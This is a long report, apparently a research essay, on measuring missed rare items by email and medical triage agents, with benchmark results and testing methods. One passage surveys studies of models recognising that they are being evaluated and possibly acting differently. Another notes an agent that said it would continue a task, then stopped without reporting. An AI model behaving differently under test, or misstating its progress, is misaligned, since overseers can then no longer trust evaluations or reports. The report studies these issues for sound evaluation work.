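| Classifier | 12c + 9.5 | 69.5 | 129.5 | 249.5 |
| Classifier with the new threshold | 7c + 39.5 | 74.5 | 109.5 | 179.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3c + 69.5 | 84.5 | 99.5 | 129.5 |
| No agent (all mail stays in the inbox) | 119 | 119 | 119 | 119 |

The last row is calculated from the formula, not taken from the study. An agent that ignores no emails and creates no tasks leaves all 119 noise emails in place. The untuned classifier is worse than having no agent at c = 10, and Gemma is worse than having no agent above c = 16.5. In the running example a miss counts as 500 minutes, so if dismissing a useless task takes a minute, c is 500. That would rule out every system in the table for this inbox. The main reason is that 29% of these emails needed action, so filtering saves little reading and risks many misses. At a base rate of 0.1%, filtering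 saves far more reading for each decisive item it puts at risk. The formula also treats a noise email left in the inbox as equal to a useless task, which seems too harsh when the owner can skip most newsletters at a glance.

Changing the rule that combines the answers helped as much as some changes of model. Foyer's rule let "noise" override everything else, so it ignored emails that the classifier had marked as both noise and needing a reply. Reversing the priority cut the classifier's misses from 12 to 9, or from 7 to 4 with the new threshold. At c = 10, the classifier with both changes had the lowest cost in the comparison, 81.5.

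These differences are based on few emails. The data are consistent with true miss rates of roughly 10% to 28% for the classifier and 2% to 12% for Gemma 4 26B. No cost difference among the leading systems was statistically significant on this sample. At c = 10, for example, the classifier with the new threshold had a cost 10 units higher than Gemma's, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 57 units lower to 81 units higher.

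The labels are uncertain as well. They cover one owner's inbox, and the main reviewer worked by correcting suggestions from AI models. When two outsiders labelled 60 of the emails without seeing those suggestions, each marked only five as needing a reply, compared with 18 in the original labels. The outsiders may not have known enough about the owner's affairs, or the owner may answer more mail than most people would. Either way, some of the 12 misses were probably emails that another reader would also have ignored.

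Lucca then added 491 emails, many of them chosen because language models seemed likely to get them wrong. In the combined set, 120 emails needed action. The classifier ignored 28 of them (23%), or 13 when its threshold was tuned to account for the weight given to each type of error. Gemma 4 26B ignored only three, but it also left 225 noise emails in the inbox and created 77 useless tasks. The tuned classifier therefore had the lowest total weighted error when a missed email was given any weight from just above 4 up to 20. The choice of emails makes this comparison unfair to Gemma and its low miss rate more impressive.

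### Urgent cases in medical triage

Studies of medical triage offer larger comparisons. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 123 cases in which a patient reveals information in up to three steps. At each of the 269 steps, the right response was one of four actions: ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or recommend urgent care. Urgent care was right at 51 steps. GPT-5.5 sorted the models' free-text answers into these actions.

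The main score was macro-F1, which gives each action equal weight. The table shows results for five of the models after they were given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Urgent steps missed, of 51 | False urgent alarms, of 218 | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
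| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.4 | 12 (24%) | 18 (8%) | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 7 (14%) | 18 (8%) | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.3 | 5 (10%) | 36 (17%) | 2.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 50.2 | 29 (57%) | 1 (0.5%) | 2.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 46.9 | 19 (37%) | 13 (6%) | 1.9 |

Across the 11 models, the separation ranged only from 1.9 to 2.5, while the share of urgent steps missed ranged from 10% to 57%. Most of the variation in misses therefore seems to come from how readily each model recommends urgent care. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, missed more than half of the urgent steps and raised one false alarm.

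Haiku had the best average score, but Opus missed five fewer urgent steps with the same number of false alarms. For someone who cares mainly about urgent steps, Opus is therefore a better choice than Haiku, however they weigh misses against false alarms. GPT-5.5 missed two fewer urgent steps than Opus but raised 18 more false alarms, so it is preferable to Opus only if missing an urgent step is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

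The short instruction raised Haiku's macro-F1 from 44.5 to 63.4, but also raised its missed urgent steps from 8 to 12. Gemini Flash Lite's macro-F1 rose from 44.7 to 56.8, and its missed urgent steps rose from 3 to 10. A developer adjusting the prompt to improve macro-F1 would have counted both changes as successes. However, average recall for urgent steps across the models rose slightly, from 73% to 76%.

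Hua and colleagues warn that their data do not support a stable ranking of the models. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases and classified the answers, including its own. But in a sample of 120 answers, two human reviewers agreed with its judgement about urgent care 95% and 99% of the time.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested systems on 300 real messages that patients had sent to a medical website. Of these, 26 described emergencies and another 37 needed a clinician's review within a day or two. Claude Haiku 4.5, given 12 worked examples, had the best macro-F1 (0.475) but missed 9 of the 26 emergencies (35%). No system in the main comparison missed fewer, though a simple word-based classifier with a macro-F1 of 0.321 missed the same number.

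GPT-4o-mini had a lower macro-F1 (0.404) and recognised 16 emergencies, but it rated 62 of the 63 emergency and urgent messages as at least urgent, compared with 55 for Haiku. It also had the lowest under-triage rate, placing 5.3% of messages below the right level. GPT-4o-mini is the safer of the two if a clinician reads everything marked urgent within the hour, but its advantage matters less if urgent messages wait two days, because it put ten emergencies in too low a category.

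None of the four leading language models placed an emergency two levels too low. But there were only 26 emergencies, so the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. The labels are also open to dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed them, and two researchers who were not acting as clinicians reviewed them and changed 38%.

### A dispute over ChatGPT Health

The reanalysis of ChatGPT Health discussed earlier used part of a larger test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the service 60 patient cases under 16 sets of conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Besides under-triaging 52% of emergencies, the service recommended too much care in 65% of non-urgent cases but did well on moderately urgent ones, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Lowering the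 threshold for recommending urgent care would not fix both kinds of error. The service's answers seem to tend toward the middle of the scale, which is a serious fault when the extreme cases are the ones that matter.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that the test's format caused many of the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required the service to choose A, B, C or D without asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five other models an asthma emergency 25 times with that forced choice and 25 times letting them answer in their own words. With the forced choice, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In their own words, all three recommended it every time. The other two models, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats.

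This is strong evidence that format can hide what a model would otherwise advise. It is weaker evidence about the product, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not use in their region. Their own check with the original prompts also suggests that format is not the whole problem. On two emergencies in 16 versions each, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care all 32 times despite the forced choice, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 16 times. The 52% figure is best read as the result for one version of one product, tested in one format over three days in January 2026.

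The format effect could also appear in an inbox. An agent that has to file each message under "now", "today" or "later" may choose "later" for a message it would have called urgent in its own words.

### Average scores and costly misses

In most of these comparisons, the system with the best average score was not the one with the fewest costly misses.

| Test | Best average score | Its misses | Fewest misses |
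|---|---|---|---|
| Lucca, emails that needed action | Trained classifier | 12 of 68 | Gemma 4 26B and Jev, 3 |
| Hua and colleagues, urgent steps, no instruction | Llama 4 Scout | 19 of 51 | Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, 3 |
| Hua and colleagues, urgent steps, short instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 of 51 | GPT-5.5, 5 |
| Zhou and Li, urgent and emergency messages | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 of 63 | GPT-4o-mini, 1 |
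| Zhou and Li, emergencies alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 26 | Claude Haiku 4.5, tied with a simple classifier |

A difference in which system ranks first is weak evidence by itself. Two unrelated rankings of 11 systems would have the same leader only one time in 11. Stronger evidence is that Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5.5 avoided misses by raising more false alarms, which most average scores penalise regardless of how much harm a miss would do.

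The choice of score may partly explain the exception in the last row. Emergencies were 9% of the messages in that test but had a quarter of the weight in macro-F1, so a system that neglected them could not lead the table. Under plain accuracy, they would have had only 9% of the weight. A low average is not a sign of caution, since Tev1 0.8B and Gemini Pro did badly on both measures.

### What agent benchmarks count

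A triaging agent has to notice important items without being asked, but benchmarks for email agents mostly test whether agents can carry out requests. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) sets 206 tasks in a synthetic mailbox, such as creating folders or arranging a meeting from a thread. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 33.5% of them, although 99.7% of its individual operations ran without an error. Because every task begins with a user's request, the benchmark can't measure how often an agent fails to raise something important unprompted. The mailbox also holds only 65 messages. If one message in 1,000 were decisive, a mailbox of that size would have about a 6% chance of containing one.

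*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring such misses. Its agents watch email, chats and other sites for an event that the user has described in advance, such as a calendar invitation about a trip to Hawaii. The best combination of model and tools, built on GPT-5.4, succeeded in 75% of 100 tasks. It succeeded in 92% of those that required only watching, but in 50% of those that required some action, often opening messages. Because these agents were told what to look for, their job was easier than watching for a legal claim that nobody expects.

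In Nathani, Zhang and colleagues' *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), an assistant watches a simulated user's phone and offers help without being asked. The best models completed about 42% of the scenarios. The main results do not separate cases where the assistant missed the need from cases where it noticed but helped badly. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent remembers to check a source that nothing on the screen mentions. Regular reminders to check raised recall but often also increased false alarms.

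Two benchmarks count how often agents miss something when nobody prompts them. In *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026), agents had to keep a user's calendar up to date from chat messages. DeepSeek-V3.2 did nothing at 21.9% of the steps where the calendar needed a change, and made changes at 96.5% of the steps where it didn't. The first figure understates its misses because any action counts as a response, even the wrong one, so an agent that changed something at every step would have a miss rate of zero. The best method tested found 58.2% of the individual changes required.

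In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people judged 8,000 responses that ten models gave to events in simulated email, calendars, chats and other apps. A response counted as "inaction" if the model stayed silent when it should have helped. The two models whose responses were most often judged acceptable, Gemini 3.8 Flash (73%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (70%), failed this way in 7.4% and 6.8% of their responses. Qwen3.8-27B never did, but it stayed silent only three times in 800 responses, and only 55% of its responses were judged acceptable. Gemini 3.8 Flash should have helped in about a quarter of the cases where it stayed silent.

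Help that comes too late also counts as a miss here. Late responses and inaction together made up 11.1% of all responses for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 10.6% for Opus 5.5. The lowest total was 6.3%, for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also more likely than any other proprietary model to act too early or do too much. Pei and colleagues found that acting too early or doing too much accounted for 61% of all rejected responses, so this is the more common fault in present models. The main results do not give recall, because they do not include the number of responses that called for help.

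The needs in both benchmarks are also ordinary and frequent. An agent could handle a rearranged meeting or a missing prerequisite for a trip very well and still be poor at recognising a once-a-year event. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends that any evaluation first state how common the needs are, because accuracy is misleading when they are rare. The inbox test by Zaman and colleagues did measure hidden messages, but only on topics that the instructions had singled out.

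None of these studies tested dots, Duet or Muse as people use them, with months of memory, thousands of possible connections and a limit on how much can be checked. Their makers do not appear to have published miss rates, which cannot be calculated from records of the suggestions users opened or dismissed. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), on programming assistants, argues that a credible claim should state which sources the system observed and how often it chose to stay silent. To measure how often a personal assistant misses things, someone would also have to read a sample of what it withheld.

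A developer who measures an agent's misses in a test may still not count its misses in daily use. Partway through the study, Lucca rebuilt Foyer around the new labels. In its first six days, the new version ignored 63 of 129 emails as noise. Lucca reports how many drafts and tasks it created in those days, but not how many of the 63 emails needed an answer.

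## How to test for misses that almost never occur

If one decisive item arrives each week, a tester will need about two years to collect 100 natural cases. Somebody would also have to read all 100,000 messages that arrive in that time, because nobody knows in advance which ones are decisive. At a minute each, that is almost 1,700 hours of work. The maker would probably have replaced the model several times before the result was ready. Quicker methods exist, but each measures something slightly different from the recall that the principal gets.

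### Planting decisive items

Bombs are also rare in airport baggage, so many airports use threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns at once whether they caught it, and the airport gets a record of their hit rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025) that the inserted images also counteract the prevalence effect by making threats less rare for the screener.

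A tester can do the same with mail by writing, say, 100 realistic decisive messages and counting how many reach the principal in time and with the important fact intact. If 90 do, the agent's estimated recall is 90%. The 95% interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 83% to 94%. In the running example, the average loss would be 85 minutes a week at the lower limit and 30 at the upper. The width of the interval depends on the number of planted messages and not on how rare real decisive items are, so 100 planted messages provide about as much information as two years of waiting for real ones.

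The tester should make 100 copies of a real week's inbox and put one of the 100 planted messages in each. If all 100 went into the same inbox, an agent that shows 20 messages a week could surface at most 20 of them. The agent must not be able to send anything from the copies, because it might reply to a planted message. The tester should also delete anything the agent remembers from the copies.

The test's correct answers also need careful design. For their inbox test, Zaman and colleagues wrote six inboxes by hand, each with at least six important messages on other subjects for comparison. They made sure that archiving was never the right action for a message on the target topic, because correct archiving would have looked the same as suppression.

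Planted items measure recall only for the kinds of decisive item the tester thought of. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find. Suppose a library of planted mail covers the kinds that make up 80% of a principal's decisive items, and the agent catches 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. The test would show 90% recall, but the agent would catch only 78% of the principal's decisive items.

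### Plants that look like plants

Screeners have reported that they sometimes catch a projected threat because the image looks artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues found two main faults, which together affected about one image in six. In some images the bomb seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. The faults were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (45%) than in images of bags (7%).

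To find out how much this mattered, they showed 83 professional screeners 600 such images, with and without the threat. Odd angles made threats easier to detect, but the apparent collisions had no clear effect. They estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without the odd angles. That is a small error, and a tester could estimate it for mail by having people rate each planted message for realism and comparing the agent's recall on convincing and unconvincing ones.

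Language models may be better than screeners at detecting that they are being tested. In 2024, Anthropic hid a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus to find it. The model found it but wrote that the sentence might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it*.

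Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models test and real transcripts, with up to five yes-or-no questions about each. The models rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, a separation of about 1 to 1.7. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

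Making tests more realistic helps only somewhat. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models saw one simulated test and one real transcript and had to pick the more realistic one. Models that could not tell them apart would pick the test half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the test 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1%. The researchers then had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of the simulation and choose the most convincing draft, which raised these figures to 26% and 6%. But the revised simulations drifted from the situation they were meant to test. A tester who revises a planted letter this way should check that the deadline is still in it.

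It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same after saying that they were being tested, but also an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Models seldom say unprompted that they are being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. They may still notice without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a detectable difference between test prompts and real ones in the internal activity of all six models it examined.

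In triage, the agent is likely to show some planted messages because they look odd, so the test overstates recall. Suppose the agent showed 90 of 100 plants, and 50 of the 100 were recognizably fake. If it showed all 50 of those, it showed only 40 of the other 50, a recall of 80%. Testers can check for this by also planting ordinary messages, such as newsletters, written by the same person in the same way. If the agent shows the fake newsletters more often than real ones, it is reacting to signs that they are fake.

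### Sampling what the agent withheld

A tester can also look for real misses in the mail that the agent did not show. Lawyers routinely do this in lawsuits, where each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails for relevant ones, usually with software that ranks them. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes the standard check, the elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents ranked below the cutoff. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

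Lawyers have good reason to check for relevant documents that their searches missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. The search probably looked successful because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant.

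Often the sample contains no misses at all. If a fraction r of the discards is decisive, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

upper limit ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If 300 random discards contain nothing decisive, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and ruling out a rate of 0.2% takes 1,500. Grossman and Cormack give a slightly higher limit, 0.23% for 1,600 clean documents, because they use a two-sided interval.

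In the running example, a limit of 0.2% on the elusion rate can't show that the agent catches any decisive messages. The agent withholds 980 messages a week, and 0.2% of those is about two, but only about one decisive message arrives each week. An agent that hid every decisive message would have an elusion rate of only 0.1%. Grossman and Cormack make the same point about a search that finds nothing in a collection where 1% of documents are relevant. Its elusion rate is only 1%, and they conclude that by itself the elusion rate "conveys no useful information". To draw any conclusion about recall, the tester has to compare the limit with the base rate.

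| Claim to support | Clean random discards needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Recall is above 0% | 2,940 | 49 hours |
| Recall is above 50% | 5,880 | 98 hours |
| Recall is above 80% | 14,700 | 245 hours |
| Recall is above 90% | 29,400 | 490 hours |

Even a very good agent would usually fail the last test. If its true recall were 95%, the 29,400 discards would contain one or two misses on average, and the chance of finding none would be about one in five.

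Other fields have had to withdraw claims for this reason. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* re-examined 981 molecular markers that seemed specific to liver cancer because they had not turned up in a small set of healthy samples. After applying the rule of three, the paper classed that absence as well supported for only eight of the markers under its main criterion.

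Elusion testing works much better when relevant items are less rare. In an example from *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, about 3% of the documents are relevant. A sample of 1,078 discards contains three relevant ones, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. A triaging agent's maker could get a similar result for messages that merely need a reply this week. The maker can also test for decisive items better than any one principal can. If 10,000 consenting users each spent a few minutes looking at three random discards, they would cover 30,000 messages.

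A count of misses includes only those the reader notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. In two studies that Grossman and Cormack cite, human reviewers found on average only 59% and 50% of the relevant documents. If a reader notices 60% of decisive messages, finding none in 1,500 discards rules out a rate above 0.33%, not 0.2%. Decisive messages are rare among the discards, so the prevalence effect will make the reader miss even more of them.

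Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing documents from every group, kept or rejected, and having someone label them without knowing which group each came from, so that the same standard applies to all of them. If a principal calls a message decisive more readily when it appears in the brief than when it is among the discards, the estimated recall will be too high. Planting a few messages known to be decisive would show how often the reader overlooks such messages.

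### Reading the doubtful ones first

A tester can save a lot of reading by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose an agent has withheld 49,000 messages over 50 weeks, and 25 of them are decisive. A second model, instructed to flag generously, marks 10% of the withheld messages as doubtful, and these include 90% of the misses.

| | Doubtful | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Discards | 4,900 | 44,100 |
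| Misses among them (unknown to the tester) | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Discards read | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Weight of each miss found | 3.3 | 29.4 |
| Misses found, on average | 6.9 | 0.1 |

This method again uses inverse propensity weighting. The tester reads 1,500 of the 4,900 doubtful messages, so each miss found there counts as 3.3 misses in the estimated total. A tester who reads 3,000 messages this way finds about seven misses, compared with one or two in a purely random sample of the same size. The estimate is still rough, but its typical error falls from about 20 misses to 11.

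The 1,500 messages read from the other group will usually contain no misses, but by the rule of three, there could still be up to 88 among the group's 44,100 messages, more than all the decisive messages that arrived in 50 weeks. The low estimate therefore depends on the second model, which may miss the same kinds of messages as the first. The tester can also use planted items to check this, by counting how many of those hidden by the agent were missed by the second model as well.

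Forgetting the weights can distort the results. Airport screeners missed only 12% of threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues deliberately took a quarter of their images from those misses, and corrected for this when they reported how common the faults were. Lucca sampled emails by the type that the old system had given them. Reweighting the sample to match the real mix of those types raised the untrained models' accuracy at identifying message type by 4 to 10 percentage points.

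Each method can also be used to check the other. An agent that catches 90% of planted messages should miss about five decisive messages in 50 weeks. If the estimate from its discards is 25, the planted messages were probably too easy or of the wrong kinds, and the real misses should be added to the library.

### Replaying the past

A tester can replay old messages that later events showed to be decisive. The principal can trace a penalty notice back to the letter that announced the deadline, or the loss of a customer back to the first complaint. The tester then restores the inbox as it stood on the day the message arrived, runs the agent, and records whether it raises the message in time to act on it.

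Legal researchers have built large collections for this kind of test. Grossman and Cormack describe one with 290,000 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, for which six professional reviewers spent six weeks labelling the messages relevant to 34 topics. They also suggest reusing a company's own past reviews. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) used 93 suspicious emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and experts judged 11 of them malicious. A single principal may be able to find 20 decisive messages in an archive. If the agent catches 18 of them, the interval for its recall runs from 70% to 97%.

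The agent must not have information that arrived after the moment being tested. Its contact list and memory need to be restored along with the messages, because the list may now include the lawyer whom the principal hired after the lawsuit, and the memory may contain a note about the case. Lucca saved an exact copy of what each model would see, so that later changes could not affect the test. In their medical test, Hua and colleagues gave each model only what the patient had disclosed so far. The model that classified the answers did not see the correct label or the patient's later messages.

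Hindsight also affects which cases the tester picks. If 50 letters each had a 2% chance of being a real claim, on average only one will look important in the archive. A fair replay includes some of the others and does not count flagging them as a false alarm. No replay can include misses that nobody discovered.

The other danger is leakage, where the model's training data reveals something about the test cases. One legal test collection has about 700,000 documents from the energy company Enron at the time of its collapse. A language model's training data almost certainly included accounts of that collapse, and perhaps the emails too, so the model may flag a message based on what came out later. Private mail from after the model's training period is safer. Hua and colleagues keep half of their test cases out of public view, and researchers must agree not to distribute them.

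Leakage can also happen within one inbox. Lucca's first split of the emails put parts of 11 conversations in both the training and test sets, and four test emails had a near-duplicate in the training set. Keeping each conversation in one set mostly solved this.

An archive also doesn't change in response to what the agent does. In the mailbox Singh and colleagues built, message lists stay the same after the agent moves something. One agent that had to sort the inbox by urgency said it would continue fetching messages, but then stopped and never produced the required report. The automatic checks for that task could not verify that an agent had sorted the whole inbox in the right order. A tester therefore has to look for the decisive message in the agent's final output.

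### Changing one thing at a time

Testers can use paired variants to find out what an agent's misses have in common, which a recall figure such as 90% does not show. The tester writes two versions of the same message that differ in one respect and checks whether the agent's decision changes.

Suppose each of the 100 plants comes in two versions, one from a known contact and one from a stranger. The agent shows 96 of the messages from known contacts and 84 of those from strangers. Its recall over both is still 90%, but it misses four times as many messages from strangers. In 14 pairs it showed only the known contact's message, and in two it showed only the stranger's. If the sender made no difference, a split at least that uneven among the 16 differing pairs would occur about once in 240 tests. This is strong evidence that the sender matters, even though 100 pairs is a small sample.

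An agent can reasonably take the sender into account, because a stranger's claim is less likely to be real. But it should still show any message worth showing. The legal letter from the earlier example would be worth showing even if it were only a tenth as likely to be real as estimated, so a somewhat lower estimate would not justify hiding it.

Tone is also easy to vary, for instance by rewriting an urgent plea as calm official prose with the same deadline. Moving the key sentence can reveal a different fault, which is that the system never receives it. Lucca's systems received only the first 1,500 characters of each email, so all of them would have missed a deadline placed after that point.

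The wording of the agent's task can matter as much as the message. Lucca asked the decision model Jev whether emails were noise in two formats. Jev was right 78% of the time when it had to choose between defined answers, and 68% when it gave a probability of "yes" without the definitions. Another model, Nimble v4-max, scored about 86% in both formats. The tester should run each version several times, because some hosted models give different answers to the same email. A difference between versions counts as an effect only if answers change more often between versions than between repeat runs of the same version.

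Removing a feature from all the mail is a weaker test. When Lucca removed the sender, the trained classifier's accuracy on message type fell by four percentage points, which suggests that it relied mostly on the text. But that drop is an average over ordinary mail, and the classifier was retrained without the sender, so the result doesn't show how an agent that normally sees senders would handle a stranger's legal claim.

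### Which scores to use

Recall at a fixed attention budget is the simplest useful score. Every agent selects 20 items a week, and the tester counts how many of them are decisive. This distinguishes an agent that cannot recognise decisive items from one that can but is too strict.

The expected time lost is the time lost to misses plus the time spent reading, as in the earlier tables. Since nobody knows exactly how bad a miss is, the tester should calculate this total for a range of assumed losses per miss. The table compares two invented agents over 100 weeks, with 100,000 messages and 100 decisive items.

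| | Strict agent | Generous agent | Shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages shown | 60 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Decisive items found | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.92% | 98.06% | 99.90% |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Weekly cost if a miss loses 50 min | 31 min | 30 min | 50 min |
| Weekly cost if a miss loses 500 min | 301 min | 120 min | 500 min |
| Weekly cost if a miss loses 5,000 min | 3,001 min | 1,020 min | 5,000 min |

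The generous agent is better whenever a miss loses more than about 49 minutes. Yet it ranks last on accuracy, below an agent that shows nothing. It also scores far below the strict agent on F1, which combines recall with the share of shown messages that are decisive, because the 1,920 false alarms lower its score even though each takes only a minute. If a miss loses 5,000 minutes, reading everything (1,000 minutes a week) would be slightly better than using either agent.

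Net benefit expresses the same trade-off through the threshold. Vickers and Elkin introduced it for medical predictions in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). The formula is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of decisive items shown, FP is the number of false alarms, n is the number of messages and p is the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains the formula's last factor with the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each false alarm counts for a quarter of a true positive.

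At the inbox threshold of 0.2%, a false alarm counts for 1/499. The generous agent's net benefit is 0.00076 and the strict agent's is 0.00040. Multiplying these by 499 minutes and 1,000 messages gives 380 and 199 minutes saved a week compared with showing nothing, which matches the table. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside curves for showing everything and showing nothing. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading its axes as "benefit" and "preference".

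Expected cost and net benefit can differ when an agent's probabilities are wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that researchers usually calculate expected cost at whatever threshold turns out best on the test data, which conceals the error. Net benefit uses the threshold implied by the stated costs. In their example, a model for ovarian cancer underestimated the risk. The stated costs implied a threshold of 10%, but expected cost was lowest at 6%. Fixing the model's probabilities improved the scores that reward correct probabilities but worsened accuracy and F1.

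The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random decisive message scores higher than a random ordinary one. Van Calster and colleagues defend it as a measure of how well a model ranks cases, even rare ones, but stress that no particular value makes a model useful. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the area unchanged, but with a separation of 2, it would reduce an agent's recall from 74% to 4% if the threshold stayed at 0.2%.

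The area can also favour the wrong agent when the probabilities are fine. An agent with a separation of 2 has an area of 0.92 and puts 47% of decisive messages in its top 20. Suppose a second agent has an area of 0.90, and its scores for decisive messages have a standard deviation two-thirds larger. It puts 60% of them in its top 20, because more of them score extremely high. The area also depends on how the agents rank the other 980 messages, which the principal will never see.

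### A reporting template

A maker could report the results on half a page. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, instructions, connected sources and test dates |
| Decisive items | Definition used; about 1 in 1,000 messages |
| Attention budget | 20 messages a week |
| Planted items | 90 of 100 shown in time (83% to 94%); 12 kinds, half from strangers |
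| Realism of plants | Recall on convincing and unconvincing plants; share of fake ordinary messages shown |
| Discards | 1 miss in 1,500 doubtful, 0 in 1,500 others; weighted estimate 3 in 50 weeks, with up to 88 not ruled out among the others |
| Replay | 18 of 20 raised in time (70% to 97%); all mail later than the model's training data |
| Paired variants | Stranger instead of known contact: 14 items lost, 2 gained, of 100 |
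| Weekly cost | 25, 70 or 520 minutes if a miss loses 50, 500 or 5,000; showing nothing: 50, 500 or 5,000 |
| Not tested | Scanned letters, voice messages, items that matter only in combination |

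## Objectives and decision rules that respect unequal costs

A developer can account for unequal costs during training by making a miss count for more than a false alarm. Alternatively, the developer can train the model to give accurate probabilities and then use the costs to set the threshold. Both methods aim to follow the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. In the running example, this rule produces the 0.2% threshold.

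### Costs in training or costs at the decision

Elkan also proved how to change the share of ordinary examples in the training data so that a standard classifier makes cost-sensitive decisions. To make a 50% threshold act like a 0.2% threshold, the developer would keep all 52 of a year's decisive messages but only one in 499 ordinary messages, or about 104 of 51,948.

Resampling, moving the threshold and changing the costs can have similar effects. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, compared the three methods on one problem. They all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, so none separated the classes better than the others.

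A threshold is easier to change, however. If the café owner's stakes rise tenfold before an opening, the developer can lower the threshold from 0.2% to 0.02% without retraining. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls this an immensely useful property of calibrated classifiers. The developer can also adjust the threshold this way when the base rate changes.

Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that the choice of design also affects what a model learns. The paper builds on *Misaligned by Design* (2025), which compares thresholds, weights, resampling and base-rate adjustments within one framework. Gans treats training as a trade-off in which finer distinctions reduce the loss but use data, computing time and model capacity. If weights reduce the reward for fine distinctions, the model learns fewer of them and its probabilities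 bunch around the average, and a threshold applied later cannot recover the distinctions it didn't learn.

Suppose 1,000 letters have an average chance of 0.15% of being decisive. An unweighted model splits them into two equal groups, at 0.05% and 0.25%, and the agent shows only the second group. Reading those 500 letters takes 500 minutes and saves an average of 625. A weighted model distinguishes the groups less well and, after conversion back to true probabilities, puts them at 0.12% and 0.18%. Neither group reaches the threshold, so the agent shows nothing and the principal loses the net gain of 125 minutes.

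Gans proves that training a calibrated model and setting the threshold afterward is at least as good as weighted training for every decision a user might face, under two main conditions. The weights must reduce the reward for learning, and it must be possible to rank the resulting models from less to more informative.

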